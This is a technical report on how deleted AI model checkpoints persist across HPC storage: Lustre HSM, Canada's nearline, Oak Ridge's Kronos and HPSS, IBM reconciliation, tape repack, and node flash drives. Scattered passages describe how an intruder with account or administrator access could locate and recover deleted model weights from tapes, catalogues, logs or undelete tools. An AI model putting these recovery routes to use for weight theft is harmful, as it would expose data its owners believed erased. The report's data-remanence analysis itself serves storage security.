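Emptying the Lustre trash can does not delete copies on tape. Some centres attach a tape library to a parallel file system and run hierarchical storage management (HSM) software, which automatically copies files to tape. The software can then free the disk space and leave only a stub, which looks like an ordinary file but has no contents on disk. When a user deletes such a file, the tape copy stays until a separate process removes it, and that process may have no deadline.

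### Releasing a file and deleting it

Lustre's HSM feature has four operations:

- Archive copies a file to tape and leaves the original on disk.
- Release frees the file's disk space and leaves a stub.
- Restore copies the contents back to disk, normally because someone has opened the stub.
- Remove deletes the copy on tape.

Haustein and Müller-Wicke (2020), in *Deploying a Solution that Combines IBM Spectrum Protect for Space Management*, describe similar steps for Storage Scale under other names. The table follows a 980 GB checkpoint through each step in turn:

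| Step on Lustre | Nearest IBM term | Name in the directory | Data on disk | Data on tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | Premigrate | Yes | 980 GB | 980 GB |
| Release | Migrate | Yes | Almost none | 980 GB |
| Restore | Recall | Yes | 980 GB | 980 GB |
| Unlink | Delete | No | None, unless a snapshot has it | 980 GB |
| Remove | Reconcile and expire | No | None | No copy that the HSM software can find |

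Releasing a checkpoint removes its disk copy but keeps its name in the file system, so anyone with permission can still open it after waiting for the tape. If the checkpoint is deleted instead, the tape copy remains, but the user can no longer open it in the usual way because its name is gone.

In OpenSFS slides on Robinhood (2013), "purge policies" are rules that release disk space while the file stays visible to users. An administrator who reports that HSM has purged a checkpoint may therefore mean only that its disk space was released, and that the complete file is still on tape.

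Amazon's hosted version of Lustre uses a linked bucket in the S3 storage service, instead of tape, as its cheaper tier. According to AWS's *Releasing files*, a released file also keeps its listing and metadata in the file system, and its contents load back automatically when someone opens it.

Releasing a file also leaves traces on the disks. According to Lustre Wiki's *Architecture*, an old design page that may differ from the current software, the metadata server releases a file only if the tape copy is complete and up to date. It then destroys the file's data objects, as it does after a deletion. A later restore writes the data to new objects, so a checkpoint that moves between disk and tape several times can leave old data in several sets of free blocks.

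Overwriting a checkpoint with zeros doesn't immediately change the tape copy. Lustre is designed to mark that copy as out of date and leave the original contents on tape at least until the software archives the file again.

### Canada's nearline storage

The Digital Research Alliance of Canada offers its users a tape-based file system called nearline, for data they don't expect to need for months. On most of its clusters this is Lustre with HSM. According to the Alliance's *Using nearline storage*, a new file is at first only on disk, and the system copies it to tape after about 24 hours. If the file stays unchanged for another 24 hours, the system removes the disk copy. Opening the file can then take from less than a minute to over an hour. Both waiting periods date from February 2019.

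If a user deletes a file from nearline, the Alliance keeps the tape copy for up to 60 days. For example, if a user writes a checkpoint there on 1 October 2026, it reaches tape on 2 October and exists only on tape from 3 October. If the user deletes it on 10 October, the tape copy can last until 9 December. A checkpoint deleted within the first day may never reach tape.

To restore a deleted file, users have to ask technical support and give the file's full path and the date of the version they want. Since staff can choose between versions, the tapes presumably also hold older contents of overwritten files. An intruder who had taken over the owner's account could send the same request if they knew the exact path, although staff might ask questions. Because support needs the path, the Alliance suggests that users keep a list in their home directory of everything they have on nearline. An intruder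 could read the names of deleted checkpoints in that list.

An older revision of the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *Using nearline storage* described a policy of keeping two tape copies, one local and one remote. The newer version gives no number, so it is unclear whether the remote copy is still policy. If it is, the Alliance has to remove a deleted checkpoint from tapes at two sites.

It is also uncertain which clusters the 60-day rule covers now. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada's notes on individual clusters refer to Béluga and Niagara, but its *ARC refresh spring update* announced a newer generation of machines named Fir, Nibi, Rorqual and Trillium. Niagara's nearline was an archive that used different software, HPSS.

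Nearline's rules on file size affect what an intruder could recover. The Alliance asks users to combine files smaller than about 10 GB and to split files larger than 4 TB. The 8,192 files of an Apertus 70B checkpoint would average about 154 MB, so a user would have to bundle them, probably with `tar` into a single file of 1.26 TB. An intruder who recovered that file would have the whole checkpoint, whereas a purge on scratch may leave only some of the checkpoint's files.

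Bundling also leaves two copies of the files until the user cleans up. The Alliance tells users to leave the source files in their original file system, build the bundle from there, and save an index of the file names in it.

A user can run `lfs hsm_state` on a file to check whether it has a copy on tape. If the output includes the word "archived", it does, and the copy will probably remain after the file is deleted. The user has to check before deleting the file, because the command only works on files that still exist.

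### How Lustre removes a tape copy

Lustre doesn't wait for the tape library when a user deletes an archived file, since that would make every deletion as slow as the tape. In the design on the Lustre Wiki, removal works as follows:

1. The metadata server unlinks the file as usual. In its changelog, a running record of changes to the file system, it notes that an archived copy exists.
2. A policy engine, a separate program that applies the centre's rules, reads the changelog and decides whether to remove the archived copy.
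3. If the answer is yes, the policy engine sends a request to the coordinator, the part of Lustre that distributes HSM work.
4. The coordinator passes the request to a node that has access to the archive, and a program there deletes the copy.
5. The program reports that it has finished, and the coordinator cancels the request. If the node crashes first, the coordinator later sends the request out again.

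Once the coordinator has a request, a crash shouldn't lose it. The weak point is the policy engine's decision, because the design allows a long delay before removal and sets no limit on it. If a centre runs no policy engine, or runs one without a rule for deleted files, these steps will never remove the copy.

Robinhood, the open-source tool that NERSC used to find old files for its purges, is also a common policy engine for HSM. CEA, the French atomic energy commission, develops Robinhood. CEA (2011) listed a "deferred removal policy" among the tool's uses with HSM.

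OpenSFS describes the delay in a related mode, in which Robinhood backed up a Lustre system to other storage. When a user deleted a file from Lustre, Robinhood kept the backup for a period the administrator could set, and the file could be restored during that time. Robinhood's Lustre HSM mode also included cleanup of deleted files and an undelete function. Canada's 60-day period may be a delay of this kind, but the Alliance doesn't name the software that enforces it.

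Robinhood handles removal separately from archiving, through a policy called `hsm_remove`, and version 3 made all policy behaviour configurable (CEA slides, 2017). An administrator could therefore set up archiving but neglect removal, since users would notice only if archiving failed. Tape copies of deleted checkpoints would then accumulate.

These copies would be hard to identify. In Lustre's design, the archive has no directories and labels each file only with its 128-bit identifier. Once a checkpoint's names are gone from the file system, someone searching the archive would find thousands of numbered objects and have little besides their size to tell model weights from simulation results.

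Robinhood's database can supply the missing names. *Robinhood 4* (Courrier, 2025) described a planned tool, `rbh-undelete`, that would recreate a deleted file from its details in the database and its contents in the HSM archive. The tool was still unfinished in September 2025, with a patch under review (Evraerd and Valeri, 2025, *RobinHood v4 Progress Report*). CEA had deployed version 4 for only a small group of users on its TERA supercomputer.

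The tool would be very useful to an administrator recovering from a mistaken `rm`. It would also make the database sensitive, because an intruder with administrator access could use the tool to find a deleted model among millions of tape copies.

If a centre combined HSM with Lustre's planned trash can, the two delays would probably run one after the other. The trash can turns a deletion into a rename, so the policy engine should not detect an unlink until the trash is emptied. With seven days in the trash and 60 days on tape, a checkpoint could last 67 days after its owner deleted it.

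### Kronos: every file on disk, with a copy on tape

Canada's nearline storage eventually keeps the main copy of a file on tape, while Kronos, Oak Ridge's archive, uses tape only for a second copy that users never access. In Lustre's terms, Kronos's software archives every file to tape without releasing any from disk.

According to *Kronos Nearline Storage System* (Miller, 2024), Storage Scale manages the system's 134 PB of disk, and IBM's Storage Archive, an HSM product, copies files to tape in a format called LTFS (Linear Tape File System). An automated policy determines which files are copied. The tape system can take in about 2 PB a day if the files are larger than 1 GB. At that rate, a 980 GB checkpoint would take about 42 seconds to copy, and a project's full 200 TB allowance would take less than two and a half hours. OLCF doesn't publish how often the policy runs, so it is unclear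 how quickly a user would have to delete a checkpoint to keep it off tape.

Files larger than 45 TB stay on disk only, according to OLCF. Files in an ordinary checkpoint are far smaller. A user would have to bundle 46 full checkpoints of a 70-billion-parameter model into one file to exceed the limit.

OLCF's guidance is inconsistent about which other files go to tape. Its summary table lists individual users' archive directories as backed up, but lists those shared within a project or with other projects as not backed up. According to another part of the same guide, Kronos backs up disk data automatically, with only the 45 TB exception. OLCF's *Goodbye HPSS, Hello Kronos* (2024) also describes two copies of all files. Users therefore can't rely on having a backup of a checkpoint in a shared directory, or assume that deleting the checkpoint removes every copy.

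Two tables also list different permissions for the project's shared archive area: 770, which admits only project members, and 755, which admits any user. If 755 is correct, users from other projects could read an archived checkpoint, because Globus gives everyone read permission on arriving files.

OLCF doesn't publish what happens to the tape copy when a user deletes a file. Dustin Leverman, who leads its storage and archive group, said in the 2024 article that when users update files on disk, the changes also go to tape. It is unclear whether he meant to include deletions. Storage staff could presumably read the tape copy, but an intruder with an ordinary account couldn't, because OLCF keeps it strictly for disaster recovery.

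Storage Archive has two operations for clearing deleted files from tape. Reconciliation compares the file system with the tapes and finds copies whose files no longer exist. Reclamation moves the live data off a partly empty tape so that the centre can reuse the tape. *IBM Spectrum Archive Enterprise Edition V1.3.2.2* (Miyoshi, Ngo and colleagues, 2022) describes them as separate procedures for the administrator. A centre could reconcile every month and still wait years to reclaim a tape that is mostly full of live files. OLCF doesn't publish a schedule for either operation on Kronos.

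### IBM's seven-day default

IBM explains more fully what happens to a deleted file in another of its HSM products, Storage Protect for Space Management, formerly part of the Spectrum Protect and Tivoli ranges. This software moves the contents of files from Storage Scale to a separate server, which can keep them on disk, on tape or in the cloud. The stub contains an identifier used to find the copy on the server.

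When a user deletes a migrated file, the server's copy remains. Haustein and Müller-Wicke describe a reconciliation script that later finds such copies by comparing Storage Scale's list of migrated files with the server's. If a file is on the server but no longer in the file system, the script marks the server's copy for expiration. The `migfileexpiration` setting determines how long the server keeps a marked copy, which is seven days by default.

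The seven days start at reconciliation, not at deletion. By default, the product reconciles every 24 hours. However, Haustein and Müller-Wicke warn that the automatic runs typically don't work on Storage Scale, because the program that launches them doesn't start in the relevant configuration. An administrator has to run the script by hand or schedule it.

They also recommend running reconciliation as rarely as possible, because comparing the lists can take a long time. For a file system whose files rarely change and stay for long periods, they suggest once a month, once a quarter or once a year. An archive of old checkpoints fits that description. IBM also offers an option for immediate reconciliation, so a centre can choose a much shorter wait.

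One reconciliation may not be enough. IBM's *SOBAR restore can lead to the deletion of migrated files during reconciliation*, an alert about a software fault, gives the order of events that leads to a file's deletion from the server: a first reconciliation, the waiting period, and then a second reconciliation. Haustein and Müller-Wicke don't mention the second run and describe the server as removing copies when they expire. If the second run is necessary, and a centre reconciles every *R* days with a waiting period of *E* days, the longest a copy can last after deletion is

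R + R⌈E/R⌉

where ⌈E/R⌉ means E/R rounded up to a whole number. With monthly runs and the seven-day default, that is 30 + 30 = 60 days. If the administrator sets the waiting period to zero, the first reconciliation deletes the copy, and the limit falls to 30 days.

The same alert shows why a centre might prefer to wait before deleting. After certain disaster-recovery restores, the fault caused reconciliation to delete the server's copies of files that were still in use. During the waiting period, administrators could rescue copies marked for deletion, but afterwards they needed a separate backup.

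Old versions of a file can stay on the server too. Haustein and Müller-Wicke show the result of a query about a file that the software had migrated on 3, 8 and 17 November 2017. The first two versions still appeared, although the server had marked both as expired at the same second on 17 November. The first version had therefore been out of date for at least nine days before the server marked it. A training run that saves each new checkpoint under the same name could leave old checkpoints on the server in the same way, if each one stays on disk long enough to migrate.

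An administrator can bring back a deleted file with the command `dsmmigundelete`, which creates a new stub for the copy on the server. With the right option, the command works even on a copy marked for expiration, as long as the server hasn't deleted it yet. IBM's *Documentation Index* for version 8.2.2 still lists both this command and the reconciliation script.

The new stub follows the settings of its parent directory instead of the file's old access control list, which can grant or deny access to particular people. If the owner had used that list to keep colleagues out, some of them might be able to read the restored checkpoint.

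Administrators can also purge migrated files with a rule in Storage Scale's policy language. According to IBM's *Purging files from external storage pools*, written for an older version, the rule calls a script that should delete the file from both the file system and the HSM store. IBM says the script can skip the HSM store if the HSM software deletes its copies automatically, as most HSM software does. With Space Management, the tape copy would then remain until reconciliation, so even a deliberate purge could leave it there for months.

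### Backups of the same files

A centre may also back up the file system. If a file has already migrated, Space Management can make the backup inside the server by cloning the HSM copy into the backup store. If the checkpoint is then deleted, two copies remain, each with its own expiry rules. According to IBM, administrators can also define extra storage pools for copies of the HSM data, so the HSM copy itself may be on more than one tape.

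Renaming a checkpoint can create another backup. Stephan Graf of Jülich, a German research centre, described this in a mailing-list exchange with Buzzard (2023), the administrator at Strathclyde. Jülich stored over 40 PB in Storage Scale file systems with HSM and had to back up files again whenever a user renamed them or their directory. Buzzard suggested making files in an archive immutable after a couple of weeks so that users couldn't rename them.

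Niagara had the same problem with ordinary backups. According to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *Data management at Niagara*, when a user renamed a top-level directory, the backup system treated the contents as new and the old directory as deleted. If a team renamed its `final-model` directory to something less conspicuous and deleted it a week later, the backup tapes could contain the model under both names.

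Backup retention periods vary as much as those for HSM. ACENET, which provides computing to universities in Atlantic Canada, keeps a file's most recent backup indefinitely while the file remains unchanged in primary storage, and for 30 days after the file leaves, according to its *Data Security Policy* (2026).

### When deletion brings a file back to disk

On Storage Scale, deleting a file that is only on tape puts its contents back on disk if a snapshot includes the file. The snapshot has to preserve the contents, but the live file has only a pointer to the copy on the server, and reconciliation would later remove that copy. Storage Scale therefore recalls the contents into the snapshot when the user deletes the file. Haustein and Müller-Wicke note that this happens whether the file migrated before or after the snapshot.

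Suppose a user deletes ten migrated checkpoints of 980 GB each to make room. The stubs took up almost no disk space, but after the deletion the snapshot contains 9.8 TB that wasn't on disk before, so the file system is fuller.

For an intruder, the recalled copy is easier to use than the one on tape, because anyone with permission can copy the checkpoint from the snapshot at disk speed, without waiting for the tape library. Snapshots would keep the recalled copy for about a week under a schedule like NERSC's and for up to 17 weeks under one like Idaho's.

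IBM advises deleting all snapshots before deleting migrated files. This is rarely practical at a centre that takes daily snapshots for all its users.

IBM's *Data loss when HSM recall to GPFS snapshot fails* describes a defect in versions 3.4 and 3.5 of GPFS, as Storage Scale was then called. A failed recall left a damaged stub in the snapshot, and the next reconciliation deleted the copy on the server. IBM told centres not to reconcile until they had installed a fix. Any centre that followed this advice kept its HSM copies of deleted files in the meantime.

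The recall shouldn't happen on Kronos, because every file's contents are already on disk. OLCF doesn't publish whether it takes snapshots of Kronos. If it does, ordinary copy-on-write would keep a deleted checkpoint in them.

### A timeline from deletion to removal

Take a centre that runs Storage Scale with Space Management. It takes a snapshot at 03:00 every day and keeps it for seven days, reconciles on the first day of each quarter, and uses the default waiting period. A user deletes a migrated checkpoint at noon on 5 January 2027:

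| Date | What happens | What determines the timing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January | The user deletes the file, and Storage Scale starts recalling its contents into the latest snapshot | No fixed deadline for the recall, which depends on the tape library's workload |
| 12 January | The last snapshot with the file expires | The snapshot schedule |
| 1 April | Reconciliation finds the copy and marks it for expiration | No fixed deadline; the administrator decides when to reconcile |
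| 8 April | The waiting period ends | Seven days by default |
| 1 July | The second reconciliation removes the copy from the server's catalogue | No fixed deadline; the administrator decides when to reconcile |

The copy on the server lasts 177 days after the deletion, and only seven of those days come from the default setting. Reconciliation can take a long time on a large file system, which would delay the last steps further.

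Other schedules give very different results for the same file:

| Reconciliation | First run after deletion | End of waiting period | Second run removes the copy | Days after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 6 January 2027 | 13 January 2027 | 13 January 2027 | 8 |
| Monthly, on the 1st | 1 February 2027 | 8 February 2027 | 1 March 2027 | 55 |
| Quarterly, on the 1st | 1 April 2027 | 8 April 2027 | 1 July 2027 | 177 |
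| Yearly, on 1 January | 1 January 2028 | 8 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 | 727 |

If the server removes expired copies without a second run, the copy lasts until the date in the third column instead. Even then, it would last just over a year if reconciliation ran yearly.

Users can't speed up a checkpoint's removal themselves, but they can ask the centre to reconcile. The automatic method can't select a single directory, so an administrator using it would have to reconcile the whole file system.

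Removing a file from the catalogue deletes the record of where its copy is but leaves the data on the tape. Deleting a file from Virginia Tech's tape archive, for example, changes only metadata, and the library doesn't load the tape, according to Virginia Tech ARC's *Migrating data off VT Archive*.

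## HPSS archives and the closure of Oak Ridge's

Many national laboratories keep long-term data in the High Performance Storage System (HPSS), archive software that IBM and five US Department of Energy laboratories have developed since 1992, according to Gerry (2026) in *High Performance Storage System*. HSM software copies files to tape automatically, but HPSS users copy files into the archive themselves, with commands such as `hsi`. So a checkpoint in HPSS is usually one that somebody thought worth keeping.

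HPSS archives can be very large. In December 2024 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts had 1.2 exabytes in one HPSS system, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had almost 3.8 billion files across two, according to the HPSS Collaboration's *HPSS Happenings and History*.

According to OLCF, HPSS at Oak Ridge wrote incoming files to disk and later copied them to tape. The software can then free the disk space and keep only the tape copy, a step known as a purge in both HPSS and Robinhood.

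### From the delete command to the catalogue

HPSS has an optional trash can, which is off by default. HPSS Collaboration's *HPSS Admin Guide* (2025) says that with it off, deleted entries are "instantaneously and irrevocably lost". Users have no command to bring a file back, but the data is still on the tape. The guide covers version 11.2. Version 12.1 followed in 2026, and the new features listed in HPSS Collaboration's *Details and Features* don't include any change to deletion.

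If an administrator turns on the trash can, HPSS moves deleted files to a `.Trash` directory, usually in the user's home directory. It adds a unique number to each name, so `weights-01` might become `weights-01.54321`. The user, or an intruder with access to the account, can recover the file by moving it out of `.Trash`.

Deleted files stay in the trash for ten days by default. HPSS has no one-step permanent deletion while the trash can is on, so a user who wants a checkpoint gone sooner has to delete it again from `.Trash`. This could be tedious for a large checkpoint because the trash has no subdirectories. The 8,192 files of an Apertus 70B checkpoint would all appear in one list with everything else the user had recently deleted.

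The ten days are a minimum, because background threads empty the trash at an interval the administrator chooses. If the administrator sets the number of threads to zero, HPSS keeps moving deleted files into the trash but stops removing them, and a deleted checkpoint stays there until someone changes the setting.

When a file leaves the trash, or straight away if the trash can is off, HPSS removes its entry from the catalogue, a Db2 database that records what is in the archive and where. After that, users can't open the file. The deletion doesn't free any space on the tape, as the counters that HPSS keeps for each tape make clear:

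| Counter | What it measures | After a user deletes a 980 GB checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Active length | Data that belongs to existing files | Falls by 980 GB |
| Max written length | All data written to the tape | Unchanged |
| Space left | Estimated room for new data | Unchanged |

### Why tape can't erase one file in place

A tape drive writes data in sequence, adding new data after the old. If it overwrote a file in the middle with zeros, it would also put a new end-of-data mark after the zeros. Drives normally don't read past that mark, so all the later files on the tape would become unreadable.

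HPSS keeps a "next write address" for each tape and adds data only there. Once a tape is full, HPSS can read it but can't write to it. To reuse the space from a deleted checkpoint, the archive has to move every remaining file to another tape and rewrite the old tape from the beginning.

### What someone could read from a cartridge

The catalogue links each file's name, owner and permissions to a position on a particular tape. Without the catalogue, an HPSS tape is a series of data blocks with markers at intervals. A short label at the start identifies it as an HPSS tape but doesn't list its contents.

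Someone who took the cartridge and had a compatible drive could still read the blocks in order, unless the centre had encrypted them. File permissions wouldn't protect the data, because HPSS's servers enforce them, not the drive. Deleted and existing files would look the same, since only the catalogue distinguishes them.

Picking out a model would probably be feasible. Common checkpoint formats have recognizable headers, and some begin with a list of the names and sizes of the model's arrays. If the team had bundled its checkpoint with `tar`, each file's name and size would come just before its contents. HTAR, a tool many HPSS users have for bundling small files, also produces tar archives.

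Recovering the whole model could be harder. HPSS can treat several cartridges as one volume and write a fixed number of bytes to each in turn, so if a volume has four data cartridges, each holds only about a quarter of any large file. A checkpoint that the team archived as thousands of separate files may also be spread over many tapes.

Other records can help locate a deleted file. Administrators back up the catalogue, and a backup from before the deletion would still include the checkpoint's entry. HPSS also logs which tapes and drives each file operation used, according to the HPSS Collaboration's *Release 7.5.2 Details and Features*. The log is meant for tracing files affected by a faulty drive, and a centre can store old logs in HPSS itself. An intruder with administrator access could use the log to learn which cartridge to look for.

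Version 12.1 introduced optional encryption that protects data only while it travels over the network, so it wouldn't stop someone from reading a stolen tape. Neither `hsi` nor HTAR supports this encryption yet.

### Repack and reclaim

HPSS reuses a tape in two steps, each of which an administrator can start from a window or a command line:

1. Repack copies the remaining files to other tapes and updates the catalogue. The old tape then counts as empty.
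2. Reclaim deletes the catalogue's record of the empty tape and creates a new one. HPSS can then write to the tape again.

As the HPSS Collaboration describes them, neither step erases the tape. An "empty" tape still holds all its old data, including the files that repack has just copied elsewhere, so repack temporarily leaves two copies of every file it moves.

After a tape is reclaimed, new data overwrites the old from the beginning. If a centre wrote 1 TB a day to a reclaimed 15 TB tape, old data near the end would remain for about two weeks. An ordinary drive normally couldn't read it, because it would lie beyond the new end-of-data mark.

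Repack can also copy deleted files to a new tape. HPSS groups smaller files into aggregates. By default, repack leaves out the deleted files and builds new aggregates from the rest, but this can make the job two to three times slower on a tape with many gaps. Administrators can choose a faster method that keeps the existing aggregates, including the deleted files. The guide recommends eventually running repack again without this option to recover the space. Until then, part of a deleted checkpoint could be on both the old and new cartridges.

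### How full a tape must be to escape repack

An administrator can give repack a list of tapes or have it select them automatically. Automatic selection is limited to tapes that are closed to new data, and the administrator can set a threshold for how full they may be. HPSS divides the total size of a tape's remaining files by the tape's estimated capacity, and the tape becomes a candidate if the result is below the threshold.

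Suppose a full 15 TB tape contains 15 checkpoints of 980 GB each, so that it is 98% occupied. The team deletes one on the first day of every month, starting on 1 January 2027. After *n* deletions, the occupied share is

(15 − n) × 0.98 / 15

With a threshold of 40%, the tape becomes a candidate after the ninth deletion, when six checkpoints remain and the share is 39.2%. Other thresholds give these results:

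| Threshold | Deletions needed | Occupied share | Date the tape becomes a candidate | Days since the first deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 78.4% | 1 March 2027 | 59 |
| 60% | 6 | 58.8% | 1 June 2027 | 151 |
| 40% | 9 | 39.2% | 1 September 2027 | 243 |
| 20% | 12 | 19.6% | 1 December 2027 | 334 |

These are the earliest possible dates. Someone still has to run repack, and each run handles a limited number of tapes, so a candidate tape may have to wait. After that, the tape has to be reclaimed and new data written over the old.

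If the team stopped after eight deletions, the tape would still be 45.7% occupied, above the 40% threshold, and the deleted checkpoints would stay on it until the centre repacked it for another reason. A single deleted checkpoint would likewise stay on a tape otherwise full of other users' permanent data, because that tape would still be about 91% occupied. If a centre never repacks its tapes, deleted data can last as long as the cartridge, unless users delete everything else on it.

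Grouping files by how long they must be kept makes tapes empty more evenly. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, has separate groups of tapes at its archive in Fairmont, West Virginia, for files that expire after one, two, three, four or five years and for permanent files. Most files on a one-year tape should expire at about the same time, so the tape can soon be reused. If a checkpoint on a five-year tape is deleted early, its data could still stay on the tape for years, until the other files expire.

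### Second copies, shelved tapes and retired cartridges

A centre can configure HPSS to write each file to more than one tape. When a user deletes the file, all copies become inaccessible, but the tapes may hold different sets of files and reach the repack threshold years apart.

A second copy may also be outside the centre, because HPSS has been able to store secondary copies with Amazon Web Services since version 11.1. Amazon's storage has a versioning feature that can keep old objects after a deletion. According to the HPSS guide, the store may contain more objects than HPSS is using when versioning is on. These could include deleted checkpoints, which anyone with sufficient access to the Amazon account could read without going through HPSS.

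Centres can also move tapes from the library to a shelf or vault. HPSS keeps these tapes in its catalogue, and staff bring them back when a user needs a file. The repack window has a separate option for including shelved tapes. If an administrator leaves it off, a deleted checkpoint stays on its shelved tape, even if the tape holds little else.

Old data can last longest when a centre moves to a new generation of tape. The administrator marks the old tapes as "retired", which stops HPSS from adding new files to them, and uses repack to copy the existing files to new cartridges. HPSS never reclaims a retired tape, so it won't overwrite the data there. The old cartridges can still contain files that users had deleted, along with complete originals of the files that repack copied. This data remains until the centre erases or destroys the cartridges, and a centre that stores its old cartridges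 may keep them for years.

Changing tape hardware may be a more common reason to repack than deletion. In Eric's *Identifying repack candidate tapes*, a discussion on the forum for CERN's tape software, a user who had deleted many files asked how to find the mostly unused tapes. Someone replied that their team chose tapes by generation "more often than not", though the software could also select them by occupancy. If HPSS centres work the same way, many deleted files stay on tape until the next change of hardware.

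Oak Ridge has replaced its tape equipment at least once. OLCF's archived page *The High-Performance Storage System (HPSS)* lists three libraries with room for up to 10,000 cartridges each. Their drives used 500 GB and 1 TB cartridges, so a full 980 GB checkpoint would have fitted on one of the larger ones. OLCF later replaced this equipment with a single library containing 85 IBM drives, according to *Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility*, a page by the library's manufacturer, Spectra Logic. The IBM drives can't read the older cartridges, so OLCF had to copy the data to new ones. It is unclear what happened to the old cartridges.

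### How Oak Ridge closed its archive

By August 2024, Oak Ridge's users had archived over 160 PB on HPSS, according to OLCF's *HPSS*. OLCF was replacing the system with Kronos and gave users six months to move their data:

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 31 July 2024 | Kronos opened to early users |
| 30 August 2024 | HPSS became read-only |
| 31 January 2025 | HPSS closed |

OLCF users had to choose which files to keep and copy them themselves with `hsi_xfer`, a tool that fetched files from tape in an efficient order. Leverman, who leads the storage group, worried that there wouldn't be enough time if everyone waited until January.

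The early figures support that concern. Kronos took in 8 PB in about its first 30 days, according to OLCF (2024). At that pace, users would have moved about 49 PB in the 184 days before the closure, less than a third of the 160 PB. The pace may well have risen after the early-user period, but Kronos had only 134 PB of disk. If all 160 PB was still in the archive, at least 26 PB could not have moved to Kronos.

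Moving a checkpoint to Kronos copied it and left the original on HPSS. HPSS was read-only from 30 August, so users presumably couldn't delete the original from then on. On the day of the closure, the tapes would have held checkpoints that users had copied to Kronos, checkpoints they had left behind, and checkpoints they had deleted but that nothing had yet overwritten.

That last group could go back years. Under its older *Data Management Policy*, OLCF kept a user's personal archive for at most three months after the account ended. Each user could store 2 TB there, enough for two full checkpoints of a 70-billion-parameter model. If OLCF deleted an archive from the catalogue, the data could still have been on tape when HPSS closed.

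OLCF warned in *High Performance Storage System* that any data left on HPSS after 31 January 2025 would be "permanently deleted" and that OLCF would no longer be able to retrieve it. Its presentation to users called the same data "unavailable for retrieval". Either phrase could be accurate if OLCF had only shut down the servers and deleted the catalogue. The data would then no longer have been referenced, but anyone with the cartridges and a suitable drive could have read at least part of it.

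The warning doesn't cover the cartridges themselves. It is unclear whether OLCF erased them, destroyed them, put them in storage or reused them for Kronos's tape copies. Reuse would gradually overwrite the old data. The library also offered encryption, which would make the tapes unreadable without the keys, but OLCF may not have switched it on.

More is known about some of Oak Ridge's disks than about its tapes, because Data Center Dynamics reported in *ORNL shreds 32,000 disk drives from Summit supercomputer* that the laboratory had shredded those drives. This suggests that Oak Ridge takes the disposal of old storage seriously, and it may have treated the tapes with equal care. But the warning to users can't prove that it did. OLCF's *2024 Notable System Changes* (2024) used almost the same words for Alpine2, a disk-based file system that closed on the same day as HPSS, even though deleting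 data from disks is very different from deleting it from tapes.

### NERSC keeps archived data indefinitely

NERSC still uses HPSS. It promises to keep a project's archived data for as long as the project has an allocation, which is a yearly grant of computing time and storage. After that, NERSC no longer guarantees that it will keep the data, but it doesn't delete the data automatically. It has no plans to delete data from HPSS, and if it had to, it would try to notify the project's leader first. It has never deleted archived files for lack of space.

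A checkpoint can therefore remain in NERSC's archive and catalogue for many years after its project ends. NERSC's administrators can read the checkpoint regardless of its permissions. An intruder who reached it through HPSS would get a complete file with its original name, without having to search a tape for fragments.

The default archive allocation is 1 TB per project, just enough for one full checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model or seven copies of its 16-bit weights. NERSC writes one copy to tape by default and keeps all the tapes on site. It advises users to make a second copy of critical data, either in the archive or elsewhere. Users who do this have to delete both copies, because HPSS stores them as unrelated files. The project's leader can ask NERSC to delete data, which is useful if the person who archived a checkpoint has left.

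NERSC used to back up home directories automatically to a special part of HPSS about once a month and keep each backup for six months. The 40 GB limit on home directories is enough for the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model. If a user deleted such a model the day after a backup, a copy could remain on tape for almost six months, while snapshots expired after seven days.

NERSC stopped making these backups on 31 July 2025 but still takes snapshots of home directories. A model saved in a home directory today and later deleted should therefore disappear from NERSC's automatic copies within about a week.

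It is unclear what happened to the backups NERSC had already made. If NERSC applied the six-month limit, the last ones expired by the end of January 2026. Its data policy still describes the monthly backups as ongoing, so it doesn't show whether the old ones expired. Even expired backups would have stayed on tape until NERSC reused or destroyed the cartridges.

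## Drives inside compute nodes and burst buffers

Drives inside a compute node are meant to keep a checkpoint only until the job ends, because the next job needs the space, whereas tape can keep a deleted checkpoint for years. Training software uses these drives because they are fast. *Frontier* (2023), a paper on the supercomputer's architecture, gives theoretical write speeds of 4.6 TB per second for Orion's hard disks and 37.6 TB per second for the drives in all of Frontier's nodes combined.

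Other machines put the flash in separate burst buffer nodes. The table compares Frontier with El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California, and with Cori, a NERSC machine that closed in 2023:

| | Frontier | El Capitan | Cori |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the flash is | Inside each compute node | In "Rabbit" nodes, each wired to 16 compute nodes | In burst buffer nodes shared by the whole machine |
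| When a user gets space | When a job that requested it starts | A fixed 200 GB per node in every job, or more on request | On request, for one job or for longer |
| What happens when the job ends | No published rule | LLNL removes the data | The software destroyed the job's storage but left persistent reservations |
| Whether anything erases the flash | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### Frontier: two drives in every node

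Each Frontier node has two flash drives with about 3.5 TB of usable space between them. Users request the drives with the option `-C nvme` and access them during the job at `/mnt/bb/<username>`. According to OLCF's *Frontier User Guide*, users have to copy their own files there before a job and back afterwards.

The two drives work as one, with each file striped across both and no spare copy. Someone who removed one drive from a node would therefore get about half of each large file, in alternating pieces.

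OLCF's table of storage areas gives purge and retention periods for Orion, Kronos and home directories but leaves out the node drives. *Frontier* mentions but doesn't describe "node cleanup procedures", which are simpler because each node runs only one job at a time. Between jobs, the scheduler runs a script that checks each node's health.

Sample printouts suggest that a new job gets almost empty drives. One in *Frontier NVMe* (Zimmer, 2023), a talk to users, shows 0.1% of the space in use. Another in *Users NVMe* (OLCF, 2021) shows 0.002% on Summit, Frontier's predecessor. Staff could get this result by deleting the old files or by creating a new file system, but the printouts don't show which they do.

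OLCF's example script uses `mv` to bring a file back from the node drives at the end of a job. Between two file systems, `mv` copies the file and then unlinks the original, so the old blocks stay on the flash. If the job crashes or reaches its time limit before that line runs, the whole file stays on the node drives under its original name, and its removal depends on OLCF's cleanup. It is unclear whether that cleanup runs before a crashed node goes back into service.

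Users who delete a checkpoint from Orion, Oak Ridge's parallel file system, may not know that it was ever on these drives. Oak Ridge's Spectral software intercepts a program's writes, puts the files on the node drives, and copies them to Orion in the background. The program needs no changes and works with a single set of paths.

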